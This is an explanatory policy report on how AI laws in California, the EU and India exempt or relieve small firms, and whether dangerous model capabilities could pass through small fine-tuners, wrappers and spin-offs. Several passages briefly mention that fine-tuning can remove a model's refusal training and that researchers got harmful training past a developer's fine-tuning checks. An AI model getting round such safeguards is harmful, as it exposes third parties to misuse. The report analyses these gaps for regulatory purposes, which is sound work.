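# Firm-size exemptions in AI law and the risk that passes through small firms

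## Who an AI law applies to, and how risk could pass through small firms

Many AI laws require less of small firms than of large ones, because testing, paperwork and legal advice burden a company of ten people more than a company of ten thousand. California's legislature applied this reasoning in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced models. In the statute's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the legislature called for a law that tracks the most serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it may then need to legislate again.

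Exempting small firms from an AI law could let risk pass through them. Suppose a law requires a large company to test its model for dangerous capabilities, meaning the ability to substantially help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and to keep those capabilities from the public. If a small firm that the law doesn't bind can get the same model, the capabilities may reach users anyway. Whether this happens depends on who handles a model between its training and its use, and on what obligations each of them has.

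### From the developer to the user

An AI model is a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that a company adjusts by training on data. Models that can write, program and answer questions across many subjects are called "foundation models" in much of the literature and "general-purpose AI models" in EU law. The company that trains such a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, is the upstream developer. Before release, the upstream developer usually adds safeguards. Some are built into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Others run on the company's own servers, where filters check inputs and outputs and staff can cut off customers who break the terms.

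A twelve-person security company that wants to find flaws in its customers' software could not afford to train a model from scratch, but it could fine-tune someone else's. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines fine-tuning as further training after the main training run, typically on a much smaller dataset and often to bring out a specific ability. The company's dataset might be a few thousand old reports of software flaws. Fine-tuning the model would make the company a downstream developer. The paper cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

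The company can fine-tune an upstream developer's model in two ways. It can use an API, a paid connection to the developer's servers. The weights then stay on those servers, and the developer can watch what the company does. Or it can download an open-weight model, one whose weights are available to anyone, and fine-tune it on its own machines. After the download, the upstream developer can see little of what happens to the model and has almost no control over it.

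A third company, with five staff, then builds a wrapper, which is an app that runs on another company's model without changing the model's weights. It writes the instructions that go to the security company's model with every request, designs a screen and a payment page, and sells the app under its own name as a checker for small web shops.

The line between modifying a model and building on it is blurry because some wrappers contain scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, split a task into steps or act on its own for a while. Scaffolding can make a model markedly more capable without further training. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the add-on techniques studied, including scaffolding and fine-tuning, raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. They therefore count scaffolding as a modification and leave out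 only firms that use a model as it is.

The user at the end of the chain may be a shopkeeper checking their own web shop for security holes, or someone looking for holes in another person's shop. Both tasks take the same skill, so the upstream developer's safeguards matter, and so does whether firms along the chain changed them.

Chains like this one are common. Williams and colleagues report that the Hugging Face hub, where people download models, hosted over 900,000 by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models, which permits some modification, grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023. A regulator supervising every link would have to deal with thousands of firms and individuals, most of whom do nothing dangerous.

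### Four tests of who owes a duty

Lawmakers therefore regulate only some links in the chain, which they choose using four tests: the firm's size, its role in the chain, the computing power used to train the model, and how the model is used. A single duty often depends on several of these tests.

Size is the easiest criterion to understand. The law sets a threshold for employees, revenue or spending, and firms below it have fewer obligations. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, commissioned by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give older examples from other fields, such as US workplace-safety rules that excuse firms with at most ten employees from keeping certain injury logs. They doubt that size thresholds suit AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a hugely influential model while being small by ordinary business measures, and in 2025 Anthropic,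 OpenAI and xAI also had rather few employees. A head-count rule would, however, cover any large manufacturer that is just trying out a chatbot.

A firm's role is what it does with the model. The EU AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers (European Commission, *Article 3*). A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system in a professional capacity. The five-person app company is the provider of the system it sells under its own name, but not of the model inside, which others made. A shop that uses the checker is a deployer.

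A firm's role can also change. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. These triggers apply regardless of how many people the firm employs. It is less clear what counts as a substantial modification. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on this, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation.

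The compute test is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is capable enough to pose what its AI Act calls systemic risk, though the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Toner and Fist, two US policy researchers, pointed out in 2023 that the most compute-intensive models then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high compute threshold automatically spares smaller developers. In practice, a compute test therefore partly acts as a size test, even where the law never mentions size.

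The EU has an extra compute rule for fine-tuners. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If our security company's fine-tuning takes 1% of the original compute, in line with the cost estimate above, it uses 10^24 FLOP, about 1/33 of the threshold. The Commission says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. The guidelines behind this rule do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

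Finally, a firm's duties can depend on how its system is used. The EU attaches its heaviest duties for AI systems to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. A checker for web shops would normally fall outside this category. If the same five people used the same model to rank job applicants, they would have to meet the duties of a high-risk system's provider once those rules start to apply, which CERRE expects in late 2027 or 2028.

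None of the four tests directly measures dangerous capability, which is what the laws are meant to control. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can test capabilities only once the model exists, and experts do not yet agree on which evaluations to trust. Outsiders must also be able to check the result. They also describe an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which was followed by widespread non-compliance.

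### Escaping a duty without a size exemption

A small firm can fall outside a law under any of the four tests, so it is easy to misidentify which one exempts it. The twelve-person security company has no duties under SB 53 because it is not a frontier developer, not because its revenue is below the $500 million at which the law's heavier duties begin. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a frontier developer is someone who has trained a model, or begun to, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP on it. A bank with 200,000 employees that fine-tuned the same model on the same data as the security company would have no duties either. The revenue threshold matters only for a company that has trained a frontier model itself and still earns less than $500 million.

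The same goes for the EU's one-third rule, which applies to start-ups and multinationals alike. Repealing every provision that favours small firms would not close either gap.

Size exemptions can also be confused with size reliefs. An exemption removes a duty, while a relief keeps the duty but makes it lighter, for instance through a shorter form or a lower fine. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the state replaced in 2026 before it took effect, contained an exemption. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a risk management programme, an impact assessment or website notices, provided they did not train the system on their own data. The exemption therefore depended on a firm's role as well as its size, and a small employer that trained a bought-in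 system on its own records would not have qualified.

The EU mostly grants small firms relief rather than exemptions. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let a small provider of a high-risk system document it on a simplified form, but the system must still meet the same requirements. Relief can cause problems if the short form omits something an inspector needs, or if a low fine makes it cheaper to ignore the rule than to comply. But the regulator still has a duty to enforce the rule, which it would not have under an exemption, so a critic who treats the two as the same will overstate how much risk the law lets through.

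### Fine-tuners, wrappers and spin-offs

Risk could most obviously pass through firms that fine-tune models, because they can change the model itself. A fine-tuner may undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, or make the model better at something dangerous. Either can happen by accident. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safeguards.

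A firm that builds a wrapper leaves the model unchanged but decides who may use it, what instructions it runs under, which tools it can operate and whether anyone looks at the logs. A careless firm could give access to a capable model to people the upstream developer would have turned away, or let the model act where it could previously only advise.

In a spin-off, a large company makes itself, or part of itself, small. Williams and colleagues describe an upstream developer that is barred from training on certain data and sets up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning instead. Toner and Fist saw a similar temptation in compute thresholds. They compared it to banking, where US institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and some customers respond by splitting large payments into smaller ones. SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning any company that controls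 it, is under its control or shares its controlling owner, so a subsidiary gains no advantage on the revenue test. The rule doesn't reach a company that passes to new, unrelated owners, because that company is no longer an affiliate.

### When a size exemption is to blame

Each of these routes is plausible on paper. For a size exemption to be the cause of leakage, though, four things must all be true:

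1. The firm escapes the duty because of its size.
2. The firm can obtain the dangerous capability.
3. The upstream developer's safeguards do not travel with the model.
4. No other law fills the gap.

A firm is exempt because of its size if the duty would apply to an otherwise identical firm with a thousand times the staff and revenue. If the duty still wouldn't apply, as with the bank above, the gap comes from the law's test of role, compute or use, and lawmakers would have to change that test to close it.

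The exemption adds the most risk when a small firm can get a dangerous capability that its users could not get themselves. An exempt firm with access only to weak models has little dangerous capability to pass on, although Williams and colleagues allow that heavy modification could, in theory, make even a less advanced model dangerous. If the capability is in an open-weight model that anyone can download, a determined attacker does not need the small firm. The exemption then matters mainly for users who lack the skill or patience to run the model themselves, and for unintended harm.

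Whether an upstream developer's safeguards still work in a product built on its model depends on whether they run on the developer's servers or are part of the model's weights. Filters and monitoring on the servers keep working when a wrapper sends its requests there, whatever the size of the firm that built it. A firm that downloads the weights gets the model's refusal training without those filters and monitoring, and fine-tuning can remove the refusal training at fairly low cost. When a firm fine-tunes a model through an API, the upstream developer can limit and inspect the training, but Williams and colleagues cite a case in which researchers got harmful training past OpenAI's checks. They also doubt that any upstream developer can foresee every risky change its customers might make.

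Other laws help only if they cover the same risk. Several apply to small firms largely regardless of size. The EU's data protection regulation covers personal data used in fine-tuning, and its Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for digital products. Neither does much to prevent someone from using the web-shop checker to attack a third party, because the first protects personal data and the second concerns the checker's own security. A ban can address a specific risk more directly. For example, the EU's 2026 prohibition on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent has no exception for small firms. Tort law, the general duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, is broader than any of these, but it applies only after the damage is done. The owner of a shop that lost its customer records would have to prove that the security company had been careless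 and that this carelessness led to the break-in, while knowing almost nothing about how the model worked.

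## What the EU AI Act excuses small firms from

The EU AI Act applies to firms of every size. A one-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system and has the same duties as a multinational selling the same thing. Small firms do get a lighter version of some duties, cheaper help and lower fines. The EU widened this relief through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

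The reliefs benefit small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million, according to a summary by the Council of the European Union (2025). A small mid-cap has outgrown those limits but has fewer than 750 employees. The Commission's other ceilings for this class are €150 million in turnover and €129 million in assets, according to a European Parliament press release about a different law. The EU created the class so that a firm's obligations would not jump as soon as it stopped being an SME. The AI Act of 2024 had reliefs only for SMEs, and the Omnibus extended most of them to small mid-caps.

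Neither definition depends on what a firm's models can do. An SME has to stay under only one of the two financial ceilings, so an AI lab with 200 staff, hardly any sales and a billion euros of investors' money in the bank qualifies, unless it has to add in the figures of linked enterprises.

### Paperwork for high-risk systems

Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation explaining how the system works, how they built and tested it, and how they manage its risks. Under Article 11, as amended by the Omnibus, SMEs and small mid-caps may supply the same elements on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some high-risk systems before sale, must accept the form.

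This lightens the duty without removing it, since the documentation must still show that the system meets the requirements. A form with a single line for test results would save a small firm a lot of work, but would also make a badly tested system harder to spot.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data handling and incident reports. The Omnibus changed little here. Providers of any size could already scale these procedures to the size of their organisation, and the new wording only adds a specific mention of SMEs and small mid-caps. Providers of every size must keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" required for compliance.

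The bigger change is in Article 63, which used to let only microenterprises meet certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. The Omnibus gives this option to all SMEs without partner or linked enterprises, raising the upper limit on staff from 9 to 249. Small mid-caps do not qualify. This relief is vaguer than the short form, because the Commission's guidelines will determine which elements firms may simplify without lowering the level of protection. The Omnibus did not change the article's second paragraph, so a firm using the option must still meet every other obligation, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents.

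None of this paperwork is due yet, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for firms of every size. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market. For example, a large vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling new copies after the deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final date for compliance, in August 2030. For the next few years, this grace period probably excuses more AI systems from more duties than all the small-firm paperwork provisions combined.

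The Omnibus also relaxed a duty for firms of every size, partly to help small ones. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee a particular level of it. The regulation's recitals (its opening explanatory paragraphs) cite the burden on smaller enterprises in particular.

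### Sandboxes, advice and fees

Articles 57 to 62 are mostly about support, including regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan, before putting it on the market. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027. Article 62 gives SMEs with an office in the EU priority access if they meet the entry criteria. Article 58 makes access free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs.

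A sandbox does offer one legal protection. Under Article 57, a participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act, though it stays liable for any damage to others. This protection covers participants of any size, so SMEs have an advantage only in getting a place.

The Commission's AI Office may also open a sandbox at EU level, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps. But under the Omnibus, this sandbox is only for systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. The five-person app company from the previous section builds on another firm's model, so it would have to apply to a national sandbox.

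Firms can also test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The Omnibus extended this option from stand-alone systems to AI in regulated products, again without a size condition.

The remaining support for SMEs does not change their duties. According to the European Commission, member states must organise training for SMEs, answer their questions about the Act and help them take part in writing technical standards. SMEs also pay lower fees, scaled to their size, for conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements, but they still have to pass the same check. If anything, these measures should reduce leakage, since a ten-person company is more likely to follow a rule that someone has explained to it.

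### Lower fines, including for banned practices

For most breaches the maximum fine is either a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99* has three levels:

- €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice;
- €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or incomplete information.

At all three levels, the ceiling is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for an SME. For a small mid-cap, the lower figure applies only at the 3% and 1% levels, so a small mid-cap that engages in a prohibited practice faces the same ceiling as a multinational with the same turnover.

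Here is how that works out for four invented firms:

| Firm | Prohibited practice | Most other duties | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME, turnover €2 million | €140,000 | €60,000 | €20,000 |
| SME, turnover €50 million | €3.5 million | €1.5 million | €500,000 |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €60 million | €35 million | €1.8 million | €600,000 |
| Large company, turnover €1 billion | €70 million | €30 million | €10 million |

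The maximum fine for ordinary breaches rises smoothly from SMEs to small mid-caps, but the maximum for prohibited practices jumps from €3.5 million for an SME to €35 million for a small mid-cap with 20% more turnover. The new small mid-cap class was meant to remove this kind of jump, but it remains for the worst offences, presumably because lawmakers did not want to lower the fines for them.

The 2024 Act already set lower maximum fines for SMEs, and the Omnibus kept them. The Act's prohibitions, including the new one on nudification apps, apply to firms of any size. But the maximum fine for breaking one is €140,000 for the smallest firm in the table and, on a literal reading, zero for a start-up with no turnover in the previous year. This is the hardest of the Act's size reliefs to defend on safety grounds, because it applies to conduct that the EU considers too harmful to allow at all.

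The low ceiling on small firms' fines matters less than it seems to, though. National penalties can include warnings and other non-monetary measures, and authorities can order a firm to withdraw a system from the market. For a company with one product, withdrawal is worse than a fine. The maximum is also not a typical fine, because authorities must consider the size of any offender and the harm it caused. The low ceiling is mainly a problem with firms that can close down and start again under another name, since losing the product does them little harm.

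### Duties on general-purpose models

The high-risk rules concern a system's intended purpose. For models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the relevant rules are those on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 and depend little on the size of the firm.

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for anyone who provides such a model. The provider must:

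- document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and show this to authorities on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A start-up could pass the compute threshold by training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens (word fragments). It would then have all four duties, no matter how few people it employed.

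Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They must protect the models against theft and tampering as well. These are the EU duties that come closest to controlling dangerous capability.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can then argue that its model is an exception. In practice, most small firms are below the threshold because they can't afford that much training, but a lab with 40 employees whose model passes it falls under the same presumption as Google.

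The fines are stricter as well. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a model provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can face a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no lower ceiling for SMEs. The company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for breaking its duties for a high-risk system, but up to €15 million, or seven and a half years' turnover, for breaking its duties as a model provider. The Commission has to keep the fine proportionate, so it is unlikely to charge a tiny firm the full amount, but a small firm still risks a much larger fine if it counts as a model provider.

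### Open models and the Code of Practice

Two provisions lighten the model rules for some providers, and only one of them depends on size.

The open-source exception is available to providers of any size, from a student to Meta. It excuses a provider from the two documentation duties in the list above if the provider releases its model under a free and open licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. According to the European Commission, the exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

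The exception for open models removes duties outright, which none of the small-firm provisions does. As a result, a small firm that downloads an open model to fine-tune may get no description of the model's abilities and limits, because the developer didn't have to write one. The Act also does little to make the firm write one itself. Article 2 of the Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI systems released under open licences unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or come under the transparency rules, such as the duty to label AI-generated content.

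The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that explains how model providers can meet their duties, does make allowances for firm size. Article 56 of the Act requires the reporting commitments in such codes to reflect differences in the participants' size and capacity. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, SMEs and small mid-caps can therefore comply in simpler ways and may, for example, be excused from some reporting. The chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so this relief applies only to the few small firms that have one.

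A small provider's legal duties stay the same when it signs a code of practice. The recitals of the Omnibus describe these codes as having "limited legal effect", and signing one does not create a presumption that the provider complies with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. The AI Office could still be too lenient with small signatories, but that would be a failure of supervision rather than a gap in the Act.

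### The one-third rule in numbers

The Act itself does not make clear when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Before the model rules took effect, the law firm Taylor Wessing thought it likely that anyone who fine-tuned a general-purpose model into a new one would be the new model's provider. On that reading, thousands of small firms would have been model providers, subject to the €15 million ceiling on fines.

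The Commission's 2025 guidelines went the other way, by setting the threshold at one-third of the original training compute.

A common approximation makes it easy to see how far most fine-tuning is from that line:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter for each token to produce a prediction, and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

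Take an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- One-third of that: 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Now let the twelve-person security company fine-tune it on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 books:

- Fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

This is 50,000 times below the line. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so only the amount of text matters. To become a provider, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of 15 trillion. Methods that adjust only some of the parameters use even less compute.

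If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, both round figures, the fine-tuning takes about 29 chip-hours and costs under $60. Reaching the one-third line takes about 1.5 million chip-hours and costs about $3 million. A well-funded start-up could pay that, but hardly anyone would need to for an ordinary product.

When a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. Even the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is almost 800 times the compute the security company used.

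A firm whose modification crosses the threshold has fairly light duties, because a recital of the Act limits them to that modification. For example, the firm would add a description of its changes and new training data to the existing documentation.

Because the line is a fraction of the compute used to train the original model, firms can do more further training on larger, more capable models before becoming subject to the model rules. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a firm could add 3 × 10^25 FLOP of further training without becoming a provider. That is three times the compute at which the EU presumes that a newly trained model poses systemic risk.

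Compute is also a poor guide to what a modification does. Training a model on a hundred million tokens of cookery advice takes as many operations as training it on a hundred million tokens about breaking into networks. The rule classifies modifiers only by how much compute they use, which is easy to calculate.

### When a change makes a firm the provider of a high-risk system

For high-risk systems, whether a firm becomes the provider does not depend on compute. Under Article 25, a firm becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use, but these criteria are difficult to apply.

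Rebranding is the simplest way for a firm to become a provider. If a recruitment agency buys a tool that ranks applicants and sells it to clients under its own name, the agency becomes the provider even if it hasn't changed the code. The European Commission's text allows a contract under which the original maker carries out the provider's duties.

A modification is substantial only if it meets two conditions, set out in the definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change when it first assessed the system, and the change must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Suppose the agency fine-tunes the tool on its own hiring records. If the maker had planned for customers to do this and had assessed the effects, the agency remains a deployer. If the maker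 had not, and the tool now marks down older applicants, the agency has probably become the provider. A few thousand records could be enough, because the test does not depend on the amount of training.

The change-of-purpose trigger is the most likely to apply to a firm that builds on a general-purpose model. A chatbot that answers questions about a bank's opening hours is not high-risk. If a small firm adapts it to decide who gets a loan, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

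Such a firm will often know little about the system it has taken over. The Omnibus therefore spelled out that the original provider must give it the technical documentation, warnings about known limits and failures, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A small firm that makes that change anyway still has all the duties of a provider, but has no right to this help.

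A small firm may have another way to get information. According to the European Commission, anyone who supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose models. The Omnibus also allows fines for firms that fail to cooperate in these ways. But a five-person company may not be able to get a large AI developer to sign anything beyond its standard terms. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, which would help, but their use is voluntary.

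### Do small fine-tuners escape through size or compute?

Small fine-tuners in the EU may escape duties mainly through the one-third compute rule, while the provisions for small firms matter much less. We can test this reading by checking which duties these fine-tuners would have without the one-third rule.

Two compute rules protect the security company with the 70-billion-parameter model, so repealing only the one-third rule would mostly add paperwork. If that rule were repealed and Taylor Wessing's interpretation applied, the company would be a model provider. It would have to document its changes, have a copyright policy and summarise its new training data, though it could skip the documentation if it released the result openly. It would not have to assess whether the model had become better at attacking networks, because that duty applies to models with systemic risk. The model's total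 compute, including original training and fine-tuning, is about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 at which systemic risk is presumed. The Commission could designate the model individually, but it would first have to know the model existed.

The result is different if the company fine-tunes a larger model, such as one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Without the one-third rule, the company would be the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to assess and reduce the risks that its changes created. With the rule, it has no duties as a model provider until its fine-tuning has used about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The original developer still has its own duties, but those relate to the model it released, and it can't fully anticipate what every customer will do to that model. Here the compute rule alone exempts a small firm from the EU's main safeguard against dangerous capability, so the reading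 is right in the case that matters most.

It fits the other firms in the chain less well. The app company builds a wrapper without training or modifying a model, so it would escape the model rules under any compute threshold. The recruitment agency becomes a provider under Article 25 however little compute it uses. Being small doesn't exempt it, but it does get a shorter form, a simpler quality management system and a lower maximum fine.

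The compute rule is also less secure than the Act's other limits, because it rests on Commission guidelines, which do not bind the courts. If the EU's Court of Justice decided that light fine-tuning can create a new model with a new provider, firms that had relied on the rule would have a model provider's duties. The Act sets no lower fine ceiling for small firms that breach those duties.

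## What India exempts start-ups from

India has no general AI law from which to exempt start-ups. An Indian start-up exemption could mean either of two narrower things. One is section 17(3) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, a 2023 privacy law, which lets the government exempt start-ups from five duties. The other is a March 2024 post on X in which a minister said that start-ups did not need permission to release untested AI models. The government does not seem to have used section 17(3) yet, and the IT ministry dropped the permission requirement 11 days after the minister's post.

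### Five privacy duties that the government could lift

The Act covers anyone who decides why and how to process people's personal data. That includes makers of AI apps and models, as the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament in December 2025, according to The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law*. Section 17(3) allows the government to exempt named firms or whole classes of firm, "including startups", from five provisions. The table, based on the official text in Government of India's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), lists each provision and the nearest duty that an exempt firm would keep.

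| Section | Duty the government could lift | Related duty that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | When asking for consent, tell people which data the firm wants, why, and how to complain | Get free, specific and informed consent |
| 8(3) | Keep data complete, accurate and consistent if the firm will use it for a decision about the person or pass it on | Correct errors when the person asks |
| 8(7) | Erase data once the person withdraws consent or the purpose has ended | Stop processing after a withdrawal; erase data on request, with some exceptions |
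| 10 | Appoint a data protection officer and an independent auditor, and assess the impact on people's rights | None |
| 11 | Give people a summary of their data and say who else has received it | Answer complaints |

Section 10 applies only to firms that the government has separately designated as significant, based on factors such as how much data they hold and how sensitive it is, so few start-ups would have those duties even without the exemption. An exempt start-up would still have to keep data secure, report breaches and get a parent's consent before processing a child's data.

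Some of the exemptions might achieve little. A firm that need not erase data after someone withdraws consent must still stop processing it, and the Act counts storage as processing. The exemption from giving notice is hard to apply because consent must be for a "specified purpose", which the Act defines as the purpose mentioned in the notice. Without a notice, it is unclear what a person would be consenting to. Section 6 also requires the firm to prove that it gave notice if a dispute over consent reaches the regulator, so a cautious start-up would probably keep giving notices.

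For AI, the accuracy duty may matter most. A job-matching start-up that uses a model to rank applicants would no longer have to ensure that the records behind the ranking were accurate. Applicants could still have errors corrected, but they would first have to know about them, and the right to see a summary of their data is another of the five things the government could remove.

The exemption would do less for a start-up that sells its software to a large employer. If the employer decides why and how to process the applicants' data, it owes the duties, even for work a contractor does on its behalf. In that case, a bank that isn't exempt would still owe the accuracy duty after hiring an exempt start-up.

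None of the five duties concerns what a model can do. The twelve-person security company from the earlier sections fine-tunes a model on reports of software flaws, and the Act would apply only to the names and other personal details in those reports. If the government granted the widest exemption section 17(3) allows, people would have less control over their data and might face more decisions based on wrong records, but the exemption would not change how much a start-up's model could help with a cyberattack.

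The Act has a larger gap that applies to companies of every size. It excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, so a company that fine-tunes a model on their public posts has no duties under the Act for that data.

### Whether any start-up is exempt today

*DPDPA Compliance for Startups*, by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, states that the government has notified no exemption under section 17(3), and advises start-ups to prepare for the full Act. The page is undated, but the Act's timetable also suggests that no exemption has been notified. Section 17 and the duties it could lift all come into force on 13 May 2027, 18 months after 13 November 2025. Until then, firms of every size are free of those duties. DPDP Wiki's *Section 17*, a compliance vendor's guide, still listed the section as upcoming in September 2026 and warned against assuming that start-ups are automatically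 exempt.

Official statements have not made this clear. In December 2025 the government told parliament that the Act and its rules provide "a simplified compliance framework for start-ups" (Press Information Bureau, *Simplified compliance framework for start-ups and certain data fiduciaries under DPDP Act*, 2025). The statement is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify any duty from which start-ups are exempt. The government was most likely referring to its unused power to exempt them.

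In January 2026 the ministry proposed to speed up parts of the Act. S.S. Rana & Co.'s *MeitY Plans To Cut Short DPDP Compliance Timeline* (2026) reports that firms designated as significant would have had to comply by November 2026, six months early, and that the power to exempt state agencies would have started at once. It does not list the power to exempt start-ups among the changes. If the ministry had a start-up exemption ready, this would have been a natural time to bring it forward.

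Section 17(5) will also give the government a much wider power to declare that any provision of the Act does not apply to a firm or class of firms, for as long as it chooses. It must make any such declaration within five years of commencement, and because the Act counts commencement separately for each provision, the five years should run from May 2027 to May 2032. The power covers even the rules on security and children's data, which the government cannot waive under section 17(3). King Stubb & Kasiva tell start-ups that those rules can never be waived, but that is true only of section 17(3).

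Anandan (2026), in *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, argues that this clause allows the government to switch off the whole law. A petition before India's Supreme Court challenges several of the Act's other exemptions, mainly those that benefit the state. By Anandan's account, it does not challenge section 17(3) or section 17(5), so a win for the petitioner would probably leave the government's power to exempt start-ups unchanged.

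Start-ups that break the Act face the same maximum fines as everyone else. King Stubb & Kasiva put these at 2.5 billion rupees for failing to secure data and 2 billion for failing to report a breach. The EU's AI Act does roughly the opposite, lowering the maximum fines for small firms but keeping nearly all of their duties.

### The advisory of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory to "all intermediaries / platforms". An intermediary is a service that stores or passes on other people's content, such as a social network. The text, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), contains several requests:

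- offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the government's explicit permission, and label their output as possibly wrong;
- prevent AI from spreading unlawful content, discriminating or threatening elections;
- mark AI-generated material that could mislead people with a permanent identifier;
- report back to the ministry within 15 days.

National elections were weeks away. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), the ministry acted after outrage over how Google's Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether the prime minister's policies were fascist. But the permission requirement had no size limit and would have covered a student's chatbot as well as Google's, if each counted as a platform.

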